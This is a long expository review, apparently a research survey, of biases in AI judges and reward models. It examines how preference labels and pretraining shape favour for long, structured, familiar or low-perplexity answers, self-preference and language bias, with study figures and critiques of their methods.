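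Yang's test is limited because it changes the question and keeps the answer the same, while preference labels don't directly determine how scores compare between questions. The reversal between the two Ai2 judges might therefore be partly an accident of training, and it wouldn't affect how a judge chooses between answers to one question. Mire and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing replies to the same African American Language question, but their comparison relies on machine translation.

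Yang also had the reward models score tokens found in only one variety's texts as one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is. All ten models gave higher average scores to dialect tokens such as "wanna" and "lil" than to mainstream ones such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is the opposite of what simple inheritance predicts, but the two lists don't match in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer in either variety.

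Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the study therefore can't identify when the disparities arise. There is only one reward model for each of the two Ai2 starting points, and Malik and colleagues tuned the training settings for each separately, so the two may differ in more than their starting model. Meta's chat version had also been through preference training, so the reversal can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone. A better experiment would train several judges from each Tülu 3 checkpoint on the same labels, then have them score answers that native speakers wrote in both varieties.

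None of this rules out a more direct effect in prompted judges, which may favour text with low perplexity.

### Preference training on forum votes

Some developers add another stage between pretraining and training on ordinary preference labels. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on votes from public forums such as Stack Exchange before fine-tuning them on human preferences. The added stage let the models learn more from a small number of labels, but the experiments used only about 5,000 human preference samples.

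Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, scaled the idea up to 15 million pairs. They took two answers to the same Stack Exchange question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs for a single pass, using the ordinary reward-model loss.

Pretraining and preference labels are hard to separate at this stage. Pretraining corpora often contain Stack Exchange posts, and the public corpus that Ahrabian and colleagues sampled does too. A model can therefore learn to predict an answer during pretraining and later learn that forum users voted for it. The votes work as preference labels, although the voters were not trying to train a judge. If another developer then starts from the resulting model, any bias it learned from the votes will look like an inherited tendency.

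Votes on a narrow subject were enough to produce a fairly general judge. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 83.3 on RewardBench, compared with 84.4 for one trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange. RewardBench also tests chat and safety, and votes on mathematics can hardly have taught a model when to refuse a harmful request. Much of the necessary knowledge was probably already in the starting model, and the votes taught the judge to use it.

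Length bias was different because it was already in the votes. Stack Exchange users tend to vote for longer answers, and the models at first exaggerated this tendency. Very early in training, a model picked the winner 82% of the time when the winner was the longer answer, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level while the second gradually rose, as training on pairs in which the shorter answer won slowly reduced the bias learned from the other pairs. The correlation between length and the models' choices weakened with more data and larger models, but it remained stronger than the correlation between length and the votes.

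The forum votes mattered less when the researchers used more ordinary preference labels. They fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. On a test of programming answers, where the forum stage helped most, it added 8.6 points when the preference dataset had 7,000 pairs, 2.9 points with 100,000 and 1.3 points with 800,000. The datasets also came from different sources, so size may not be the only cause. But the pattern resembles the one in Christian and colleagues' experiments, where the choice of Llama or Gemma as the starting model also made the most difference when labels were scarce.

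## What the preference labels teach about length and style

The case that a judge's tendency comes from its labels is strongest for length. Researchers can count how often a dataset's labels favour the longer answer, train a judge on them, then change the labels and retrain. The *WorldPM* experiments showed part of this pattern, since forum voters favoured longer answers and the judges trained on their votes favoured them more strongly.

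### Early reward models and length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, starting from the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. WebGPT contains human verdicts on long answers to open questions, and Stack contains Stack Exchange answers with their votes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the loser. The researchers tested each reward model by measuring the correlation between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt.

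| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same, after balancing the labels | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| The same, after adding mismatched answers | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

If length and reward were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that the longer of two answers got the higher reward about 76% of the time. In the WebGPT labels, the longer answer won only 56% of the time.

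To balance the labels, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, whatever the difference in length. This removed the correlation with length on two of the three datasets, even though the underlying language model was the same. The Stack result is more convincing because that judge still picked the better answer 61.9% of the time, down from 70%. The WebGPT judge fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it also lost nearly all its ability to judge quality.

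RLCD is the exception, because a judge trained on its balanced labels still gave much higher rewards to longer answers. The answers written under the better prompt may have been more detailed, so the judge could have learned to reward detail and therefore favoured longer answers in new text. The preference for length could also have come from Llama. Singhal and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with another language model, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

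Chat models trained on these rewards picked up the length preference. On WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length. The researchers also trained a model with the reward model replaced by a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. A simulated panel of annotators preferred this model to the original 56% of the time, and preferred the model trained on the real reward to the original 58% of the time.

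### How a weak skew becomes a strong one

A judge's verdicts can exaggerate a preference in its labels even when it has learned them perfectly. Suppose it can only tell which of two answers is longer, and the longer one wins 55.7% of the training pairs. The loss is lowest when the judge gives the longer answer a 55.7% chance of winning, which requires a score gap of log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. A developer who picks the answer with the higher score will then get the longer one every time.

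A judge that can also recognize quality picks the shorter answer whenever that answer's lead in quality is worth more than 0.23 points. Length therefore decides more verdicts when the judge is worse at recognizing quality. This may be why the WebGPT judge, the least accurate of the three, followed length most closely even though its labels were the least skewed.

Training also favours features that differ strongly between the winner's and the loser's representations. In the gradient formula for a linear head, a feature that differs twice as much gains weight twice as fast, so its effect on the score gap grows four times as fast. The starting model determines the size of that difference. It can therefore affect how quickly a judge learns to prefer length, compared with something subtle such as factual accuracy, even when the preference for length comes entirely from the labels.

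Singhal and colleagues found signs of this by tracking the reward model's score gap on every training pair over several passes. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the model was confident and right, the longer answer had usually won. Where it was confident and wrong, the shorter answer had nearly always won. A fairly small set of easy pairs may therefore have taught the model to rely on length. (Influence functions, a method of data attribution, can identify individual length-biased labels.)

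If reliance on length comes partly from a lack of better cues, supplying another cue should weaken it. The researchers added pairs in which a previously rejected answer was labeled as better than a good answer to a different question. Although these pairs teach relevance and were not aimed at length, they roughly halved the WebGPT correlation and reduced the other two by about a third, with no loss of accuracy. The result also supports Sun and colleagues' argument for comparing answers to different prompts.

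### Five features in the Skywork labels

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended the question to five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They studied four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

Ordinary answer pairs differ in many ways at once, so the researchers made counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. For example, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove the jargon. The judges compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. The researchers used 100 questions for each feature, and three people also each judged every pair.

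The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, their choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, it differed in more than 50% of cases, which is worse than choosing at random.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair had list-like structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

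The Skywork labels favoured structured answers 65.5% of the time and the judges favoured them 89.5% of the time in the counterfactual pairs, but these percentages measure different things. In the Skywork data, a structured answer might lose because it is wrong or off topic, and the counterfactual pairs remove most such differences. People also chose the structured version of the counterfactual pairs about as often as the judges did. Jargon is a better example of judges exaggerating a preference in the labels, because the judges strongly favoured it, people did not, and the labels favoured it only slightly.

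The judges' treatment of vagueness is harder to attribute to the labels. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the Skywork labels as with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs, yet the judges departed from those choices more than half the time. Three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also diverged from people most on vagueness and length. The cause may be something other than the Skywork labels, such as similar labels at several companies or a tendency the models had before training on any labels. The labels also don't easily explain the results for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where the T5 judges favoured lists even though these were about equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers.

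Overall, the paper reports that the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. Both figures come from the counterfactual pairs, so they measure disagreement between judges and people rather than how training on the labels affects a judge.

The researchers then made new training pairs from Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the losing answer, and the original winner stayed the winner, so every new pair counted against the feature. After the judges were trained further on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the average gap between how often judges and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average disagreement on individual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

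Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, where the judges had not been choosing the altered answer more often than people did. Training on labels that penalize a feature can evidently make a judge penalize it more than people do.

This experiment shows that labels can change these preferences, but not that the original labels created them, because suitable labels might remove a preference inherited from pretraining just as well. The main results also average over the Gemma and Llama judges. Separate results would have been a useful comparison, since all four judges had the same preference data.

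### Judges that penalize long answers

By 2026, several reward models had a length bias in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues tested this on school mathematics, where an answer can get much longer without becoming more correct. A Llama chat model solved each problem many times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A judge with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the short or the long version of the correct solution.

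A reward model that OpenAssistant released in 2023 usually chose the correct solution when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models did the reverse, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the preference data to remove a bias toward wordy answers.

The change of sign is good evidence that any inherited preference for length does not determine the direction of a judge's bias. Careful selection of labels can apparently reverse that bias, as it did for structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. The change of sign is much weaker evidence that labels caused the older model's preference. That model is built on DeBERTa, a small language model whose architecture and pretraining task differ from those of Llama and Qwen. It also couldn't distinguish correct short solutions from incorrect ones,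 so it had little besides length to judge by.

The direction of the length bias also depends on the test. Skywork's Llama-based model is among those that penalize wordy mathematics, but its reward rises with length on the varied answers in RewardBench 2 (a correlation of 0.27). The correlation for the DeBERTa model is 0.61. Longer answers may be better in much of RewardBench 2, while almost 500 words is a lot for a school mathematics problem.

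Current judges' scores track length much less closely than those of judges from 2023. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 across five models, including DeBERTa. In a similar test with eight answers, the 2023 judges had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72.

### Changing the labels and keeping Llama

A better comparison would vary the labels while keeping the language model fixed. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the results for one. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases. For the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the better answer in each pair and lengthened the worse one. A stronger Gemini model then checked that the better answer was still better, which left 291 pairs. A judge's sensitivity is the percentage of its originally correct verdicts that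 became wrong after the rewriting.

| Developer of the reward model | Starting model | Sensitivity to length |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 31.8% |
| Ai2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 38.2% |
| Ai2 | Llama 3.1 8B, finished Tülu 3 | 30.8% |
| Skywork, first series | Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 22.2% |
| Skywork, second series | Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 15.5% |
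| Skywork, second series | Qwen3 8B, chat | 12.5% |

The three Ai2 judges come from Malik and colleagues' study, and their results differ by at most 7 points. Each percentage is based on about 240 verdicts and has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so these differences may be due to chance. By contrast, results for three judges built on Meta's chat version range from 15.5% to 38.2%, depending on who trained them and when. Replacing Llama with Qwen in Skywork's second series changes the result by only 3 points.

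This is the best available evidence that a reward model's length bias depends mostly on its preference training, but it isn't conclusive because the developers used different training settings as well as different labels. The Ai2 judges also share a pretrained model, so the comparison can't detect a preference that every version of Llama has.

In a more controlled experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained reward models from chat versions of Qwen and Llama on the same preference data. Average sensitivity over nine biases was 33.3% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama. They then added losing answers that GPT-4o had written to combine subtle errors with a conspicuous feature, such as great length or confident language. With the training method unchanged, these additions cut Qwen's sensitivity to 14.4%. Also improving the loss function brought it down to 12.2%, and the same combination brought Llama's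 to 9.3%. The additional labels affected sensitivity far more than the choice between Qwen and Llama did.

The new data may have replaced one bias with another. After training, the Llama judge was right on 77.2% of the original pairs and 83.7% of the rewritten ones, where the worse answer had the conspicuous feature. A judge that ignored the feature should do about equally well on both. The judge had probably learned to penalize answers with the feature, although the check by the stronger Gemini model could also have made the rewritten pairs easier.

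### Removing a direction from the activations

Developers can also reduce a length bias without any retraining. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal state h at the last token of each correct mathematics solution. They subtracted the average for the short versions from the average for the long ones and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction u, which they used to edit the state of any new answer:

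h_new = h − (u·h) u

If the score is r = w·h + b, the edit subtracts (u·h)(w·u) from it. The score changes only if h has a component along the direction u and the head gives u some weight. *BiasReducer* applies the same basic idea by editing the head instead.

The edit reduced the difference between short and long solutions, and it also worked on other text. On RewardBench 2, the DeBERTa model's correlation with length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the judges chose from 64 mathematics answers, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the chosen answer was correct slightly more often.

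The method also worked for hedging. Before the edit, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure". Afterwards, they tended to score the hedged version higher when they couldn't identify the right answer and the direct version higher when they could.

Completely removing related directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen judge, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the matching Llama judge. Those directions probably held useful information in the Llama judge. Skywork trained both judges with the same pipeline, so the starting model may affect how a judge represents confidence even when the labels are the same.

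This method worked less well for sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement with the user could make judges less likely to endorse a wrong suggestion, but it also made them less likely to endorse a right one or caused other problems. These results don't show where a bias came from. A starting model could already have represented length as a direction before preference labels attached a value to it, but the labels could equally have strengthened that direction.

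The researchers also found a preference for the styles of particular language models, which they think is too entangled with content for one direction to remove. They calculated the average log-probability per byte that each of ten chat models assigned to 4,800 answers. For each model m and answer y, they then compared this figure, s_m(y), with the median for the other nine:

relative familiarity = s_m(y) − median of the others

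A positive relative familiarity means the answer is unusually typical of model m. The correlations between relative familiarity and reward were mostly weak, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in reward rankings associated with style, about 1% on average. For individual language models, though, correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variance.

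Preference labels could produce this effect, because preference datasets contain many answers from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A judge may learn from them that answers in one model's style tend to win. But a judge could also favour text that resembles the output of its starting model, as Malik and colleagues found. The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Prompted judges compared with people

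Companies keep the labels behind most prompted judges secret, so researchers can't count or balance them. In JudgeBiasBench, prompted judges varied even more than reward models on length. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 66.0% of its correct verdicts after the rewriting, o4-mini 30.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.2%. Qwen3-8B reversed 41.2% as a prompted judge, compared with 12.5% for the reward model that Skywork built on it. Preference training seems to have removed most of Qwen3-8B's sensitivity to length, although part of the difference could arise because the reward model scores each answer separately, while the prompted judge reads both in one prompt.

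Zhou and colleagues say length bias persists across judges because of stylistic preferences acquired in pretraining. They did not test this, and their reward-model results suggest that later training stages matter more, at least for differences between judges.

A human baseline helps to show how much of a judge's preference for longer answers is excessive. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, each on five criteria, and gave the same pairs to twelve prompted judges. The judges favoured the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people did 60.2% of the time. Measured from an even split, the human preference for longer answers was therefore about two thirds as large as the judges'.

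| Language | People favouring the longer answer | Judges favouring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% |
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% |

The judges' lean rises and falls with the human one, with a correlation of about 0.83 across the seven languages. A fixed bonus for length would not produce this pattern. The judges are probably responding to much of the same content as people, with an extra lean towards length in most languages. (The questions and the models that wrote the answers also varied somewhat, so the differences aren't purely due to language.)

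Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did, by margins ranging from 1.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 11.3 for GPT-4o mini. On overall quality, the judges matched people almost exactly when the two answers were of similar length, but favoured the longer one by an extra 9.1 points when it was at least twice as long. When the human label was a tie but a judge chose a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. One annotator labelled each pair and another team member reviewed the label, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure how often people disagree with one another.

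The preference for longer answers may disappear when a judge scores one answer at a time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, gave six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed criteria and asked for marks out of ten. Most gave wordy versions slightly lower marks than the originals. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78. But the test had only 50 questions, and the researchers had chosen them because GPT-4o gave the original answers its highest marks, so longer versions had little room to score higher.

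### Length as a sign of information

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because a longer answer usually contains more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects a judge mainly through this added information. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of desirability (such as whether it is correct, consistent and inoffensive) and "information mass", which they estimate from the entropy of the text given the question.

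The test of this idea used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost when their information mass was about the same, so the judge wasn't choosing on length alone. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of information because it measures how unpredictable a text is, not how useful. It also tends to rise with every added sentence that isn't a repetition. Hu and colleagues found that it rose steadily with word count, so their detailed answers were longer as well as more informative. The repeated and padded answers are better evidence because they separate length from information.

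*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges comparing answers about images also favour the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when the less informative answer was correct in 32% of pairs, but fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers raised that share to half.

If people prefer informative answers and these tend to be longer, labels will favour length even if nobody cares about length itself. A judge can learn this pattern correctly and then favour answers that are long for some other reason. Selecting labels so that length no longer predicts the winner may also remove some of the reward for information, which could help explain why newer judges penalize long solutions. The starting model also matters, because a judge can reward information separately from length only if its representation distinguishes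 the two.

### The missing measurement in pretrained models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have directly measured whether a model with only pretraining prefers longer answers when it acts as a judge. Summed log-probabilities tend to favour short answers, but we can't infer from this which of two answers a pretrained model would choose if prompted to compare them.

The nearest result is the 31.8% sensitivity of the Ai2 judge that started from pretrained Llama. That judge had already been through preference training, so the figure combines any effect of Llama's pretraining with the effect of the labels. Singhal and colleagues' results with balanced Stack labels suggest that a judge need not favour length if its labels don't. However, they tested only one language model that way, and the RLCD result conflicts with this interpretation.

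Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could show pretrained models a few judged comparisons, with the longer answer winning half of them, and then ask them to judge short and long versions of equally correct answers. They could also train reward models from several pretrained models on the same length-balanced labels. If the judges still favoured length, and by different amounts, the difference would have to come from pretraining or from how each model learned from those labels.

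## Do judges favour text they find probable?

Pretraining teaches a model which text is probable, so a preference for probable text is the most obvious way pretraining could affect a judge's verdict. The familiarity hypothesis is that judges mistake predictable text for good text.

A prompted judge need not favour text it finds probable. Its verdict is a letter or a number, and the probability of the verdict "A" differs from the probability of answer A's text. But the model also predicts each next token as it reads an answer, so its internal states hold information about how surprising the answer was, and this could affect the verdict.

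Good writing tends to be more predictable than bad writing, since typing errors and garbled sentences are improbable. Even an ideal judge would therefore favour probable text to some extent. Researchers usually call this preference a bias only if the judge favours such text more than people do.

### Perplexity in numbers

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · sum of the tokens' log-probabilities)

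Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Replacing the last token with a rarer synonym of probability 1/64 doubles the perplexity to 8, although the meaning hasn't changed.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it doesn't favour short answers the way a summed log-probability does. It also depends on the model, so the same answer might have a perplexity of 4 under one model and 8 under another.

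### Three early studies

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate machine-written summaries of news articles. The summaries came from SummEval, a dataset with expert ratings of 16 summaries for each of 100 articles. The researchers grouped the summaries by rating and calculated each group's average perplexity under text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. These are the results for coherence:

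| Rating | Average perplexity when GPT-4 gave the rating | Average perplexity when experts gave the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

Perplexity was 2.81 lower for texts GPT-4 rated 5 than for those it rated 2, but the difference was only 0.44 for the experts' ratings. GPT-4 also tended to give higher coherence ratings when the original article had lower perplexity, which fell from 8.32 at a rating of 2 to 6.51 at a rating of 5. The experts' ratings showed almost no such pattern. This could be because GPT-4 prefers familiar text or because it had more trouble following unfamiliar articles.

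In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) put the judge's scores and human scores on the same scale, then correlated the difference between them with the log-probability of the text. For sentences describing structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama-2-13B. For corrections of ungrammatical sentences, it was 0.43 and 0.21. Both judges showed more bias when rating the descriptions for relevance than for fluency. This makes sense, because predictability is a reasonable sign of fluency but a poor sign of relevance.

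Each prompt originally contained eight randomly chosen examples with scores. When Ohi and colleagues replaced these with eight human-scored examples on which the judge had been strongly biased, Llama's correlation on the descriptions fell from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's fell only to 0.32. A few examples can therefore weaken the bias without changing the model's weights. The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-3.5's probabilities and used Llama's instead, so the GPT-3.5 figures show only that it overrated text that was probable under Llama.

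In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) attributed judges' preference for their own answers to familiarity. They tested eight judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people voted between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.520, was GPT-4's self-preference score, the highest of the eight judges.

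Errors in the human votes could produce such a score even if the judge were unbiased. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will vote for the other model in 140 pairs, but GPT-4's answer was better in 95 of these. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 32% of the votes against GPT-4 and 99% of the votes for it, giving a self-preference score of 0.67. The real voters preferred GPT-4 in 88% of its pairs, close to the 86% in this example, so the score of 0.520 is a poor guide to how biased GPT-4 was.

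Wataoka and colleagues grouped the answer pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the win rate at a given perplexity difference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own answers because these have low perplexity, and that authorship itself matters little.

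The analysis excluded GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because its probabilities were unavailable. One of the open judges, a version of Pythia tuned on OpenAssistant conversations, does not fit the perplexity explanation well. It favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and its own answers had lower perplexity than other models' answers, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Noise in the human votes would also make people's preference for low-perplexity text look weaker than it is.

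### Self-preference at similar perplexity

If perplexity explains self-preference, a judge should not favour its own answers over other models' answers of equal perplexity. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on rubric grading, where the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a list. Two of their three benchmarks do not use human votes. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests.

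The researchers looked only at criteria an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. If a judge makes this mistake 18% of the time for its own answers and 12% of the time for unrelated models' answers, its self-preference ratio is 1.5. For GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was about 20, although GPT-5 was the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On HealthBench, which contains medical conversations, the ratio ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. HealthBench has no objective answers, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

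They then divided the answers into four equal groups by perplexity, separately for each of nine open judges. The table shows the ratios in the lowest-perplexity group.

| Benchmark | Self-preference ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that self-preference persists after controlling for perplexity. The result for code supports them, but the HealthBench ratio is very small and the IFEval ratio shows no self-preference. The group is also wide, since it contains a quarter of all answers. Nearly all of the judges' own answers fell into it, and they may still have had lower perplexity than the other models' answers in the group. Matching each answer with one of nearly equal perplexity would be a stricter test.

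Self-recognition separated the code results more clearly. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. But recognition could depend on familiarity, so the two explanations overlap.

### Answers from the same family

A judge that favours familiar text should also favour answers from other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with chat models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, none of them its own, in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts.

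The obvious measure of favouritism, how much more often a judge supports its own family's answers than the others, mostly reflected the quality of the answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 points and the Yi judge didn't favour its own at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three, a gain of 7.6 points. Gemma gained 8.4 points, Qwen 7.6 and Llama 3.4. These figures are probably conservative, because 55% of the pairs got a different winner when the answers switched order, and the researchers counted those as ties.

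The judges also gave much higher probabilities to answers from models in their own family, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). The researchers then used shared family to predict which answer a judge would support, controlling for quality, length and style. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.35 (a coefficient of 0.299). When they also controlled for the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the multiplier fell to about 1.12 (a coefficient of 0.116, or 61% smaller).

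The researchers stress that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even when the variables are unrelated. Shared training data could also make a judge both better at predicting a related model's answer and more likely to prefer it. On the other hand, the researchers measured log-probability over only the first 400 characters of each answer. A rough measure of familiarity would leave some of its effect in the family coefficient, so a better measure might have produced a larger reduction.

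Controlling for human judgments of quality barely changed the family coefficient, which was 0.382 with the control and 0.370 without it on the pairs that had those judgments. Judges therefore probably do not favour models from their own family only because those models give better answers, though the two annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs. The favouritism could still come from any stage of training, since models in the same family share more than their pretraining.

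### English answers and perplexity

Most pretraining corpora contain far more English than any other language, which could make English answers more familiar to a judge. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. A judge favours English if it is right more often when the correct answer is in English.

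When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, even though the prompt told them to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, the results varied widely. Aya Expanse, a multilingual chat model, almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a multilingual judge, almost always favoured the other language. Familiarity with English alone therefore doesn't determine which answer a judge will favour. The two models differ in their pretraining and their later training, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage caused the difference.

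Perplexity was hard to measure because short exam answers look nothing like a chat model's usual replies. The researchers collected each judge's own reply to the question and had GPT-4.1 fit the exam answers to the style of that reply. They then calculated perplexity over only the words that stated the answer.

For M-Prometheus, the difference in perplexity between two answers had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the strength of the preference, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variance. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity improved predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

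Zhou and colleagues conclude that perplexity can't fully explain language bias. That seems right, but equal perplexity may not mean equal familiarity in two languages. Tokenizers often cut words in less common languages into many pieces, and once a model has read the first few, the rest are easy to predict. This can lower a text's average perplexity even if the text as a whole is unfamiliar. The researchers also point out that errors in their rewritten answers could make perplexity look less important and language more important.

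Familiarity seems to influence verdicts without determining them. The link with perplexity is weak, and the results for dialect are similar. All the pretrained models predicted African American Language less accurately, but the reward models disagreed about which variety to score higher. Model-specific style also had only a weak average effect on reward models' scores.

### Favourite scores

A prompted judge may also assign higher probability to some verdicts than others before it is given an answer to assess. This is a separate bias, because it concerns the judge's own output rather than the text under review. A judge that scores nearly every answer "4" doesn't favour any of them, but its scores will hide differences between them.

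When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for marks out of 100, the models gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92 and hardly ever gave a mark from 1 to 60.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured such favourites by asking five judges for random numbers on the scoring scale. They then corrected the judge's logit for each possible score:

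corrected logit = original logit + λ · (log of the uniform probability − log of the measured probability)

With five possible scores, the uniform probability is 0.2. If the judge answers "4" 40% of the time when asked for a random number, the correction with λ = 1 halves the odds of a 4 relative to a score that the judge picks 20% of the time. The researchers chose λ separately on held-out examples.

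The correction worked best when the request for a random number also included the instructions for the grading task. It raised the five judges' average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72 on a test of sentence similarity. Most of the gain came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average of the other four judges rose from about 0.75 to 0.78. The correction made little difference to the judges' helpfulness scores for chatbot answers.

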